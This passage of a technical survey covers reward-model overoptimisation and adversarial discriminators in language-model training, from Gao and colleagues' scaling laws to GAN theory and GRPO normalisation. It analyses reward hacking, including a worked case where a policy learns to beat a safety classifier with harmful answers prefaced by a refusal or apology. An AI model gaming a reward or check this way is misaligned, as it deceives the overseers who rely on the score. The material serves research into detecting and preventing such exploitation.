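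Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For normally distributed quality and error with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Halving the error's standard deviation therefore cuts its share of the top score from a half to a fifth. Independent normal errors make selection less effective, but in this model stronger selection always raises average quality. The best of 10,000 responses has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. Quality has risen, although the gap between score and quality has also widened.

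A reversal needs errors that favour bad responses. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ shows how this works, because the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reward $r$ is a response's quality plus an error, the error multiplies the response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the error. With a penalty as weak as $\beta = 0.001$, even a small overestimate of quality makes a response far more common.

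A chat model might give three types of response. The safety classifier scores blunt harmful responses 0.05, safe ones 0.90, and harmful ones disguised by an opening refusal 0.95. The disguised ones are rare at first, so the classifier looks excellent when tested on the starting model's outputs.

| $\beta$ | Blunt harmful | Safe | Disguised harmful | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.65 |
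| 0.1 | 0% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 32% | 68% | 0.93 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.95 |

The score rises throughout the table, while safety rises to nearly 98% and then collapses. As $1/\beta$ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score over the policy's current responses, so it improves as long as better responses tend to score higher. At the start, most of the variation is between blunt harmful responses and safe ones, which the discriminator ranks correctly. Once training has removed the blunt ones, the remaining variation is between safe responses and disguised harmful ones, which the discriminator ranks in the wrong order. Further optimisation therefore shifts the policy from safe responses to disguised harmful ones.

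Real training runs usually stop well short of the ideal policy for their $\beta$, and dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation changes their scale. The rows are therefore better read as stages of optimisation than as forecasts for particular settings.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which went into training smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each of these proxies and used the large model's score as the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

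$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

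Gao and colleagues attributed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Noise like that in the normal example makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attributed the $\beta$ term, which eventually lowers the gold score, mostly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. The larger of two policies exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

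The same rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical run, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score had climbed to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

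Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. No policy can then gain more than

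$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of $K$ allows about as much selection as taking the best of $e^K$ samples. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the data, extra optimisation has no information left to use.

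Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. With $p = 1$, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%.

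The theory treats each response's quality as unrelated to every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise, so it is a little surprising that the formula fits them so well. The experiments were also limited to selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed model. A policy updated step by step during training can reach responses that the fixed model would almost never produce.

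### Memorised reference data

A discriminator trained on provenance labels makes errors partly because the number of reference responses is limited. Its ideal score is a density ratio between two distributions, but training provides only samples from each.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) compares a high-dimensional normal distribution with a finite set of samples from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is $\log 2$, its maximum, however many samples there are, because a fresh draw never exactly matches a stored sample and an unrestricted discriminator can therefore always tell them apart. By this measure, a policy that matched the reference source perfectly would still look as different as possible from a finite set of reference examples, while one that had memorised those examples would look perfect.

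Real discriminators are restricted to the functions that a network of a given size can compute. Arora and colleagues therefore define a weaker measure, the neural net distance. It is the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a class $\mathcal F$ can produce between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[D]\,\big|$$

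For a discriminator with $k$ parameters, the distance measured on samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distance once there are roughly $k\log(k/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This formula doesn't include the dimension of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the proof covers the space of possible discriminators with a finite grid. The proof bounds the sampling error at all grid points simultaneously, then extends the bound to the discriminators between them, whose outputs are nearly the same as those at nearby grid points.

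By the same theorem, however, such a discriminator cannot distinguish a full distribution from a set of about $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples of it, so a small distance does not imply that the distributions are alike. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes this conflict in general terms. A class of discriminators must be small for its measurements to carry over to new data, but it must also be rich enough to detect every difference between distributions.

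A safety discriminator that is too small can miss differences between the policy's responses and the vetted ones, and some of those differences may be harmful. A large one can overfit, and the theorem does not guarantee that it won't. For 7 billion parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound requires more than 700 billion samples, whereas *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used about 200,000 teacher responses. That many samples would be sufficient but may not be necessary, since pretrained networks often generalise much better than their parameter counts suggest. Whether a particular discriminator has overfitted therefore has to be measured.

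Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, made that measurement for image GANs. They trained the same model on subsets of a collection of face photographs. Every run began well, but image quality later got worse, and this happened sooner with fewer photographs. The decline began as the discriminator's scores for real and generated images drew apart. Held-out real photographs scored more and more like generated ones, so the discriminator had learned to recognise its training set instead of real faces. One of their measures divides the gap in average score between training and held-out photographs by the gap between training photographs and generated images. It is 0 without overfitting and 1 when held-out photographs score the same as generated images. The same check would work for text. If vetted responses average a logit of 4 in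 the training set and −1 in a held-out set, and the policy's responses average −2, the gaps are 5 and 6. The measure is then 5/6, which means that new safe responses score almost as badly as the policy's.

Overfitting also makes a discriminator easier to exploit. Karras and colleagues report that their overfitted discriminator came to rely on a few features, so the generator could produce images that otherwise made no sense. They prevented this by randomly distorting every image the discriminator saw, for example by flipping or shifting it, and by distorting the images more when they measured more overfitting. A few thousand training images were then often enough for good results. Text has no distortions as safe as these, since changing one word can make a harmless instruction dangerous.

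### A loss that falls without a better ratio

A developer might hope to notice such problems in the discriminator's training loss. But the loss can improve while the estimated density ratio gets worse, as Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, show. They call this train-loss hacking. One of the losses they study is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\rho(y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\rho(y)\big]$$

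where $p$ is the reference distribution, $q$ the policy's and $\rho$ the estimate of $p/q$. With unlimited data, the true ratio minimises it. Suppose the two distributions are identical, so that the true ratio is 1 everywhere and the loss is −0.5. On finite samples with no responses in common, a flexible network can output 100 on every reference response and 0 on every policy response. Its loss is then −100, and its estimates are useless.

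Binary cross-entropy has the same weakness even though it can't fall below zero, because the network can still reduce it by pushing its output up on the reference samples. Kato and Teshima found that capping the output didn't help, because networks tended to settle at the largest output allowed. Train-loss hacking can occur even if the true ratio is never large, whereas the density-chasm problem from the previous section arises when the two distributions are far apart.

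Their correction uses a known upper limit on the true ratio. This limit implies that one part of the loss cannot be negative with unlimited data. A negative value on the samples is therefore a sign of overfitting, and the corrected loss does not get lower when this part falls below zero. The limit does not have to be tight, but the ratio between two chat models may be so large that any valid limit would constrain very little.

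A discriminator can also reach a low loss while providing little useful information about the policy's own responses. The Bradley-Terry loss in adversarial distillation compares a teacher's response with a student's, never two student responses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that a discriminator can therefore separate teacher from student well and still give all the student's responses nearly the same score. Noise can then determine much of the update, as in a density chasm.

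### Shortcuts

A discriminator can also generalise well to new data and still measure the wrong thing. If an easily detected feature correlates with quality in the training data, the discriminator can score that feature instead of quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may always score longer answers higher, and the policy will then lengthen its answers beyond the point where length helps.

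*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This shortcut is dangerous for safety training because refusals often begin with an apology. A classifier that relies on apologies would pass a harmful answer that opens with "I'm sorry", much like the disguised responses in the Jev experiments.

Damani and colleagues tested the effect of a shortcut in VARL, their method of combining a checkable reward with a discriminator. The task was to write short stories. A language model judged whether each story was better than a human one, and the discriminator judged whether it resembled human writing. In one version the discriminator read the whole story, and in the other it read only another model's description of the story's plot, style and tone.

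The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues do not trace the swings step by step, but refitting the discriminator could plausibly explain them. If the policy's stories are shorter than human ones, the discriminator rewards length, and the policy may overshoot. After the next refits, the discriminator rewards brevity instead. When the discriminator read descriptions rather than full stories, training was steadier and the policy's stories won more often against human ones.

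This is a single comparison on one task, but it supports choosing the discriminator's input carefully. Giving the discriminator a summary of what a response helps the user do might expose harm behind an opening refusal, but the policy could learn to exploit the summariser's errors too. Correcting for one known shortcut may also not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

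### A frozen discriminator against an updated one

All of these errors exist before the policy starts to exploit them. An experiment by Chi and colleagues with generative adversarial distillation (GAD), their method for imitating GPT-5-Chat, shows how quickly exploitation can follow and how much difference refitting makes.

The discriminator in GAD is a copy of the small model, or student, with an added output layer that turns the last token's internal state into a score. In a warm-up pass over the training data, the student learns to predict the teacher's responses word by word, while the discriminator learns to score those responses above the student's. The two models then train against each other for two more passes, taking turns updating.

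For the comparison, Chi and colleagues gave another student the same kind of warm-up, then froze it while they trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes. This gave the discriminator ample training on the initial student's outputs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student. After around 300 steps, the student was still able to exploit it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set.

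There was no such explosion with the updated discriminator. Chi and colleagues describe training as stable for thousands of steps, although their schedule was about 2,400 steps, of which roughly 1,600 were adversarial. This is still several times longer than the frozen discriminator lasted. The policy algorithm was the same in both cases, so a stale discriminator is the most likely cause of the difference.

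The evidence that the updated discriminator was free of exploitation is weaker. In this comparison, the sign of possible exploitation was response length rather than a gold score. On the main test set, the GAD students' responses were 13–33% longer than the teacher's, while students trained only to predict the teacher's text stayed within about 3% of the teacher's length. GPT-4o rated the GAD students higher, but its instructions asked it to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoints they evaluated partly for acceptable length. Human raters preferred the GAD students in most comparisons, so the improvement was probably real, but some exploitation of length may have remained.

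A safety application would also face less obvious failures. Anyone can see that a response has grown to 1,300 tokens, but a harmful response of ordinary length with a polite opening would stand out less.

### Which error is it?

The policy may have produced overlong responses because the discriminator had learned to treat length as a sign of the teacher, or because the discriminator's training data contained no 1,300-token responses and it scored them more or less arbitrarily. In GAD, refitting the discriminator corrects both errors, because the new responses go into the "low" class and the teacher rarely produces similar ones. With other kinds of labels, the right fix depends on whether the error is random, a shortcut, or the result of missing data.

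Random error changes when the developer retrains the discriminator with a different random start or a different sample of the same data, so several discriminators trained this way will disagree about which responses deserve the top scores. More data reduces this error, and so does averaging several discriminators. Repeating the same data may not reduce it. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. More data can help even when the labels are quite noisy. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons, the gold score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

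Retraining a discriminator on more data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answers on that data. Discriminators trained on the same data are likely to learn the same shortcut, so averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and their agreement doesn't show that they are right. A developer can test for a shortcut by changing only the suspected feature, for instance by adding an apology to a harmful response and checking whether the score rises. To remove the shortcut, the developer can hide the feature from the discriminator or add labelled examples in which relying on the feature gives the wrong answer.

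Missing data is harder to detect from the original examples, because the discriminator may be accurate on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, stresses that good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. To test for this problem, the developer can have a trusted judge label a sample of the policy's latest responses, then compare the discriminator's accuracy on that sample with its accuracy on held-out original data. If accuracy is much lower on the latest responses, the developer can add labelled examples of such responses to the training data or limit how far the policy moves.

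New data can also displace old data. Ma and colleagues give the example of a policy that shifts from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. A discriminator trained only on the latest responses then learns a great deal about refusals but almost nothing about invented answers, which the policy can still produce.

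## Why can a discriminator that is too accurate stop teaching the policy?

Refitting a discriminator on the policy's latest outputs can make it so good at recognising them that its scores stop helping the policy. GAN researchers ran into this problem early. In theory, they should have trained the discriminator almost to its optimum before each generator step, since it would then give the best estimate of how far the generated images were from real ones. In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved, for reasons Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) worked out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

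### The perfect-discriminator theorems

A small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that makes such images from 100 random numbers can't reach most of them: its outputs lie on a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions inside the much larger space. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for the usual kinds of neural network, and they cite evidence that real images are also concentrated on a thin surface. Their argument then goes as follows:

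1. **Separate regions.** Suppose the real and the generated images occupy two bounded regions with a gap of width $\delta$ between them. A smooth function can equal 1 everywhere within $\delta/3$ of the real images and 0 everywhere within $\delta/3$ of the generated ones. As a discriminator, this function has an accuracy of 100%. It is also constant around every image of either kind, so its gradient there is zero.
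2. **Thin surfaces that cross.** Two curves drawn in a plane may cross, but normally only at isolated points, and a random draw from either curve almost never lands on one. The same holds for thin surfaces in more dimensions, unless they line up exactly, and the slightest random shift would undo that. A perfect discriminator therefore still exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both surfaces.
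3. **No credit for being close.** The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is then $\log 2$, its maximum, and both KL divergences are infinite. This is true however close together the surfaces lie, so the generated images could look excellent without these measures improving at all.

Real discriminators only approximate the perfect one, $P^*$. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the approximation error, counting errors in both the probability and its slope, and let $M$ bound how strongly the generator's output $g_\theta(z)$ responds to its parameters $\theta$. The gradient that reaches the generator then satisfies

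$$\Big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-P(g_\theta(z))\big)\big]\Big\| \;<\; M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The proof is mostly the chain rule. The gradient is the slope of $P$, multiplied by the generator's response and divided by $1-P$. On generated images, the perfect discriminator has $P^*=0$ and zero slope, so a trained discriminator within $\varepsilon$ of it has a slope below $\varepsilon$ and a denominator above $1-\varepsilon$. With $M=10$, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the bound on the gradient from 1.11 to 0.01. A developer using this loss therefore cannot have both an accurate discriminator and a useful gradient.

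To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were very good, and it sometimes took fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the gradient available to the generator had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in what they call the best case.

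### Unstable updates in place of vanishing ones

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the weak gradient and suggested that the generator minimise $-\log P$ instead of $\log(1-P)$. The gradient then has $P$ in its denominator. When the discriminator is confident, the probability $P$ and its slope are both close to zero on generated images, so each update divides one number that is mostly approximation error by another.

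Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the two errors as independent normal noise. Each coordinate of the update then follows a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed and has infinite variance. Larger batches don't help, because the average of many independent Cauchy draws is spread just as widely as a single draw. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption. But when they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with this loss, the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator trained, except with the generator that had already converged. These updates made the images noticeably worse.

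The alternative loss has a flaw even when the discriminator is optimal and the distributions overlap. The update follows the gradient of $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\text{JSD}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the data distribution, $q$ is the generator's distribution, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The JSD term is subtracted, so it pushes the generator away from the data. The KL term penalises the generator heavily for fake-looking images but hardly at all for leaving out kinds of image, which fits the tendency of GANs to produce good but repetitive samples.

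### What a language model loses

The theorems don't apply directly to chat models. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so the policy and the reference source overlap and no discriminator can be perfect. The discriminator's slope doesn't matter either, because no gradient passes through sampled text. GRPO uses only the scores of the responses that the policy produced. The policy could therefore learn from a discriminator that was flat around each response, as long as different responses got different scores.

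The policy therefore depends on the differences between scores for the same prompt. For a reward $r$ with average $\bar r$, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2}$$

The inequality limits the gradient as the bound for GANs does, with the standard deviation of the reward in place of $\varepsilon$. If all responses score nearly the same, the gradient is nearly zero. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance flattens the training objective no matter how accurate the reward model is. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a less accurate one whose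 scores vary more. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with this. They also showed that the same reward model can give usefully varied scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, so a developer can't judge a reward model without looking at the policy it will train.

How closely the scores cluster depends on the labels. With provenance labels, every response in a group belongs to the "low" class, and a near-perfect discriminator gives all of them a probability close to 0. With harm labels, a group can contain both classes, so even a perfect classifier can still provide a training signal. If one of eight responses is safe, and a perfect classifier gives it 1 and the others 0, the group-relative advantages are +2.65 for the safe response and −0.38 for each of the others. The signal disappears only when all eight responses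 are safe or all eight are harmful.

Such uniform groups become more common as training goes on. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off at the same time. *COPO* (2025) traces the problem to prompts that have become too easy or are still too hard for the policy, and describes an existing fix, DAPO, which filters out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. In safety training, a group of all-safe answers needs no correction, but filtering out a group of all-harmful answers leaves the policy's harmful behaviour on that prompt unchanged.

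### Near-ties and the division by the spread

An exact tie wastes computation but doesn't mislead the policy. A near-tie can do more damage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation hides how small the differences are:

| Scores of four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.335 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0012, 0.0013 | 0.00115 | 0.000112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

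The discriminator is almost certain that all four responses in the second row came from the policy, yet the advantages are the same as in the first row. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely helps here. A constant of 0.000001 would shrink these advantages by less than 1%, and even 0.0001 would only roughly halve them.

Suppose real differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of $s$ to the scores in a group, and independent errors contribute $e$. The correlation between the advantages and true quality is then about $s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. With $s = 0.1$ and $e = 0.01$, the correlation is 0.995. If the discriminator becomes so confident that $s$ falls to 0.0001 while $e$ falls only to 0.0003, the correlation drops to 0.32, but the advantages stay as large as before.

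A discriminator's errors are a fixed function of the response until the next refit. If it slightly overrates responses that begin with a greeting, it does so in every group, and the division turns a difference of 0.0001 into a consistent push towards greetings. Errors that changed at random with every batch would partly cancel out.

Leaving out the division avoids this amplification. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared training with and without the division, using a reward that measures quality in fine steps. The version without division instead multiplied all advantages by a fixed factor of 6. It improved faster and reached a higher peak on both training and validation reward. This was a single diagnostic run, and neither measure was a gold score in the sense used here.

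Removing the division also helps less than it seems to, because most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates by their recent size. Without the division, prompts with clear differences in score usefully count for more than prompts with near-ties. But if the scores are nearly equal on every prompt, Adam largely restores the size of the update, and errors can steer the policy again.

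### Logits after the probabilities have saturated

A developer can also use the discriminator's logits as the reward, since they stay separated even when the probabilities are all close to 0. Logits of −12, −10 and −8 are 2 apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.000006, 0.000045 and 0.000335. Those probabilities differ so little that they give almost no signal unless the developer divides the rewards by their spread.

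The choice between a probability reward and a logit reward resembles the choice between the two GAN losses. When the probability $P$ is small, $\log(1-P)$ is approximately $-P$, so the original loss corresponds to a probability reward. $\log P$ is almost equal to the logit in this case, so the alternative loss corresponds to a logit reward. The logit keeps the signal from vanishing, but differences between logits may contain little information.

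Once the discriminator is very confident, the loss barely depends on the exact logit, as in a density chasm, so training almost stops adjusting the logit. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same effect in classifiers that separate images from random noise. They can become highly accurate without learning anything meaningful about images, and then their weights practically stop changing.

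Finite data makes this worse. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at $m$ and $-m$. The true log density ratio at a point $x$ is $2mx$, so a classifier should learn a weight of $2m$. But if every sample from the first curve is positive and every sample from the second is negative, a larger weight always lowers the loss, so the fitted weight goes to infinity. With $m=4$, the correct weight is 8, but with 1,000 samples from each curve the fitted weight goes to infinity about 94% of the time. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with $m^2$. Rhodes and colleagues point to a similar theoretical result, that estimating the KL divergence takes a number of samples exponential in the divergence.

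In these bell curves, the points keep their order even when the weight is infinite. But a neural network can separate two sets of responses in many ways, and these can rank the policy's responses differently. The logits still carry some information, because a pretrained network has learned a lot about text before it becomes a discriminator. Chi and colleagues used logits as the reward in their distillation method, GAD, and their student models improved. But the training loss does little to ensure that the ranking is right, so a developer has to check it against trusted labels.

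### Keeping the two models in balance

Several methods try to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy. One is to warm up both models before they train against each other. Chi and colleagues tested this on a student with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o's ratings:

| Training | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's text only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
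| GAD with both models warmed up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the student's warm-up, both models started from the original chat model. Chi and colleagues attribute the lower score to the wide gap between student and teacher, which made the student's responses too easy to recognise. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a student that had already learned from the teacher was paired with a discriminator that had not, and adversarial training added nothing. A weak discriminator therefore did more harm than one that could easily recognise the student's responses. Replacing the usual 3-billion-parameter discriminator with one of 7 billion lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and going from 7 to 14 billion lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's from 50.8 to 50.5.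 These differences are small, but neither shows a benefit from making the discriminator larger than its student.

Another option is to update the discriminator only when the policy has caught up. In VARL, Damani and colleagues first trained the discriminator alone for 20 steps, then used the 80% accuracy threshold described earlier to decide when to update it. They also used the plain probability as the reward and did not divide by the spread. Together, these choices make an overconfident discriminator fairly safe, because its scores flatten and the policy gets only a small update from them instead of a full-sized one in an arbitrary direction. Damani and colleagues say that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

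Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a similar gate in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, where they trained a model to play chords to a live melody. Training on a learned reward for harmony had made the model repeat a few simple chords that scored well. They added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those in a dataset of songs, and used $-\log(1-P)$ as a further reward. For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when this reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0, which for a single sequence corresponds to a 63% probability of being real. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the remaining 800 steps. They also countered the runaway weights described above by softening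 the labels slightly, so that the discriminator no longer gained from pushing its probabilities to 0 or 1.

With the discriminator, the melody note belonged to the chord 49.7% of the time on test melodies, compared with 47.6% for the same training without it. A measure of diversity rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the real songs. The gain in diversity held across three random seeds and with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread. Twelve experienced musicians who played with the system rated it significantly higher than an earlier model trained only for harmony, both on how fast it adapted and on how much control they felt they had. These results are good evidence that a refitted discriminator can reduce exploitation of another reward, but they don't show how much the gate contributed, because the main comparison removed the whole discriminator. Doubling the weight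 of the discriminator's reward lowered the harmony figure to 45.6%, below the figure without a discriminator.

Gates of this kind pose a particular risk for safety training because they depend on averages. Suppose the discriminator gives most of the policy's responses a probability of 0.1 but gives a disguised harmful type 0.95. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the rewards are 0.11 and 3.00. If 10% of responses are of the disguised type, the average reward is 0.39 and the gate stays shut. It opens only when the disguised type reaches about 31% of responses. An 80% accuracy threshold, applied only to the policy's responses, would open the gate at about 20%. Until the gate opens, the discriminator stays frozen while the policy learns to exploit it. A gate based on the highest-scoring responses instead of the average would open sooner.

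Reward clipping limits the scores themselves. If logits are limited to the range from −5 to 5, the earlier responses at −12, −10 and −8 all score −5. Their unreliable ranking becomes a tie, so the group has no effect on the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested five clipping ranges on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model and found little benefit. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% with clipping and 58% without it.

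Arjovsky and Bottou addressed this problem by adding random noise to both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator. The noise spreads each thin surface into a cloud. Once the clouds overlap, the optimal discriminator has a slope again, and its gradient moves generated images towards nearby real ones. Limiting how steeply the score can change serves a similar purpose.

The generator's gradient must also pass through noisy images. Otherwise, training does not push the discriminator to correct errors that lie exactly on the thin surface of images the generator can produce, which is the only place the generator searches. The generator can then exploit those errors by finding meaningless images that score well. This kind of continuous noise can't be added directly to text, but a developer could add it to the internal activations that a probe reads.

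### The risk of a weak discriminator

All of these methods except warm-up limit the discriminator or its scores. Fanconi and colleagues worry instead that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator undertrained, which makes its reward noisy and easier to hack. They trained it alone for 250 steps and then updated it three times for every policy update, whereas Wu and colleagues' second phase averaged one discriminator update for every 30 policy updates. Fanconi and colleagues' ablations don't vary the number of updates, so they don't test the concern directly, but Chi and colleagues' result without the discriminator's warm-up indirectly supports it.

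The two recipes suit different labels. Fanconi and colleagues wanted to learn a reward for good reasoning from experts' worked solutions. They labeled a policy solution "high" if its final answer matched the expert's and "low" otherwise, and they added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the "low" class. The discriminator therefore had to tell the policy's good solutions from its bad ones, which is the distinction that group-relative advantages depend on.

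On grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, changing the labels mattered far more than clipping. With labels that recorded only the source, the trained policy solved 31% of problems, and the discriminator scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. With labels based on the answer, the policy solved 56% and the discriminator ranked the correct solution higher 77% of the time. Adding all the types of deliberate error raised the discriminator's figure to 85% but left the policy's at 56%.

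With provenance labels, further training can make the discriminator more confident about a response's source without improving its ranking of the policy's own responses, so there is a good case for limiting its training. When the policy's outputs appear in both classes, fitting new data better generally improves the ranking, and more updates are useful as long as the discriminator doesn't overfit. This second case includes labels from an outside judge of harm, if the judge is reliable. A separate reward also helps. In VARL and the music model, it keeps guiding the policy when the discriminator's scores flatten or its training lags behind the policy's. Fanconi and colleagues' policy had only the discriminator's reward.

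A trusted judge's labels on the policy's latest responses can reveal missing data and also show which of these problems a run has. If the discriminator recognises the source of responses almost perfectly but ranks the latest ones no better than chance, more training on the same labels is unlikely to help. If it ranked earlier responses well but ranks the latest ones worse, it has fallen behind the policy and needs more updates. If two discriminators trained from different random starts disagree about the responses in a group by as much as the scores vary within that group, the advantages are mostly error.

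Discriminator accuracy near 50% may mean that the policy has become as good as the experts or that it has found a way to fool the discriminator, so Fanconi and colleagues treat it as a good sign only if the policy also solves more held-out problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a separate reward for every token, it solved only 38% of grade-school math problems, compared with 86% for a single score per solution and 70% for plain imitation. They attribute the low score to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which made the reward noisier. In mathematics, researchers can detect such a failure immediately by checking the answer key, but with a safety discriminator they need a gold score.

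## Does refitting on the policy's latest outputs stop the exploitation?

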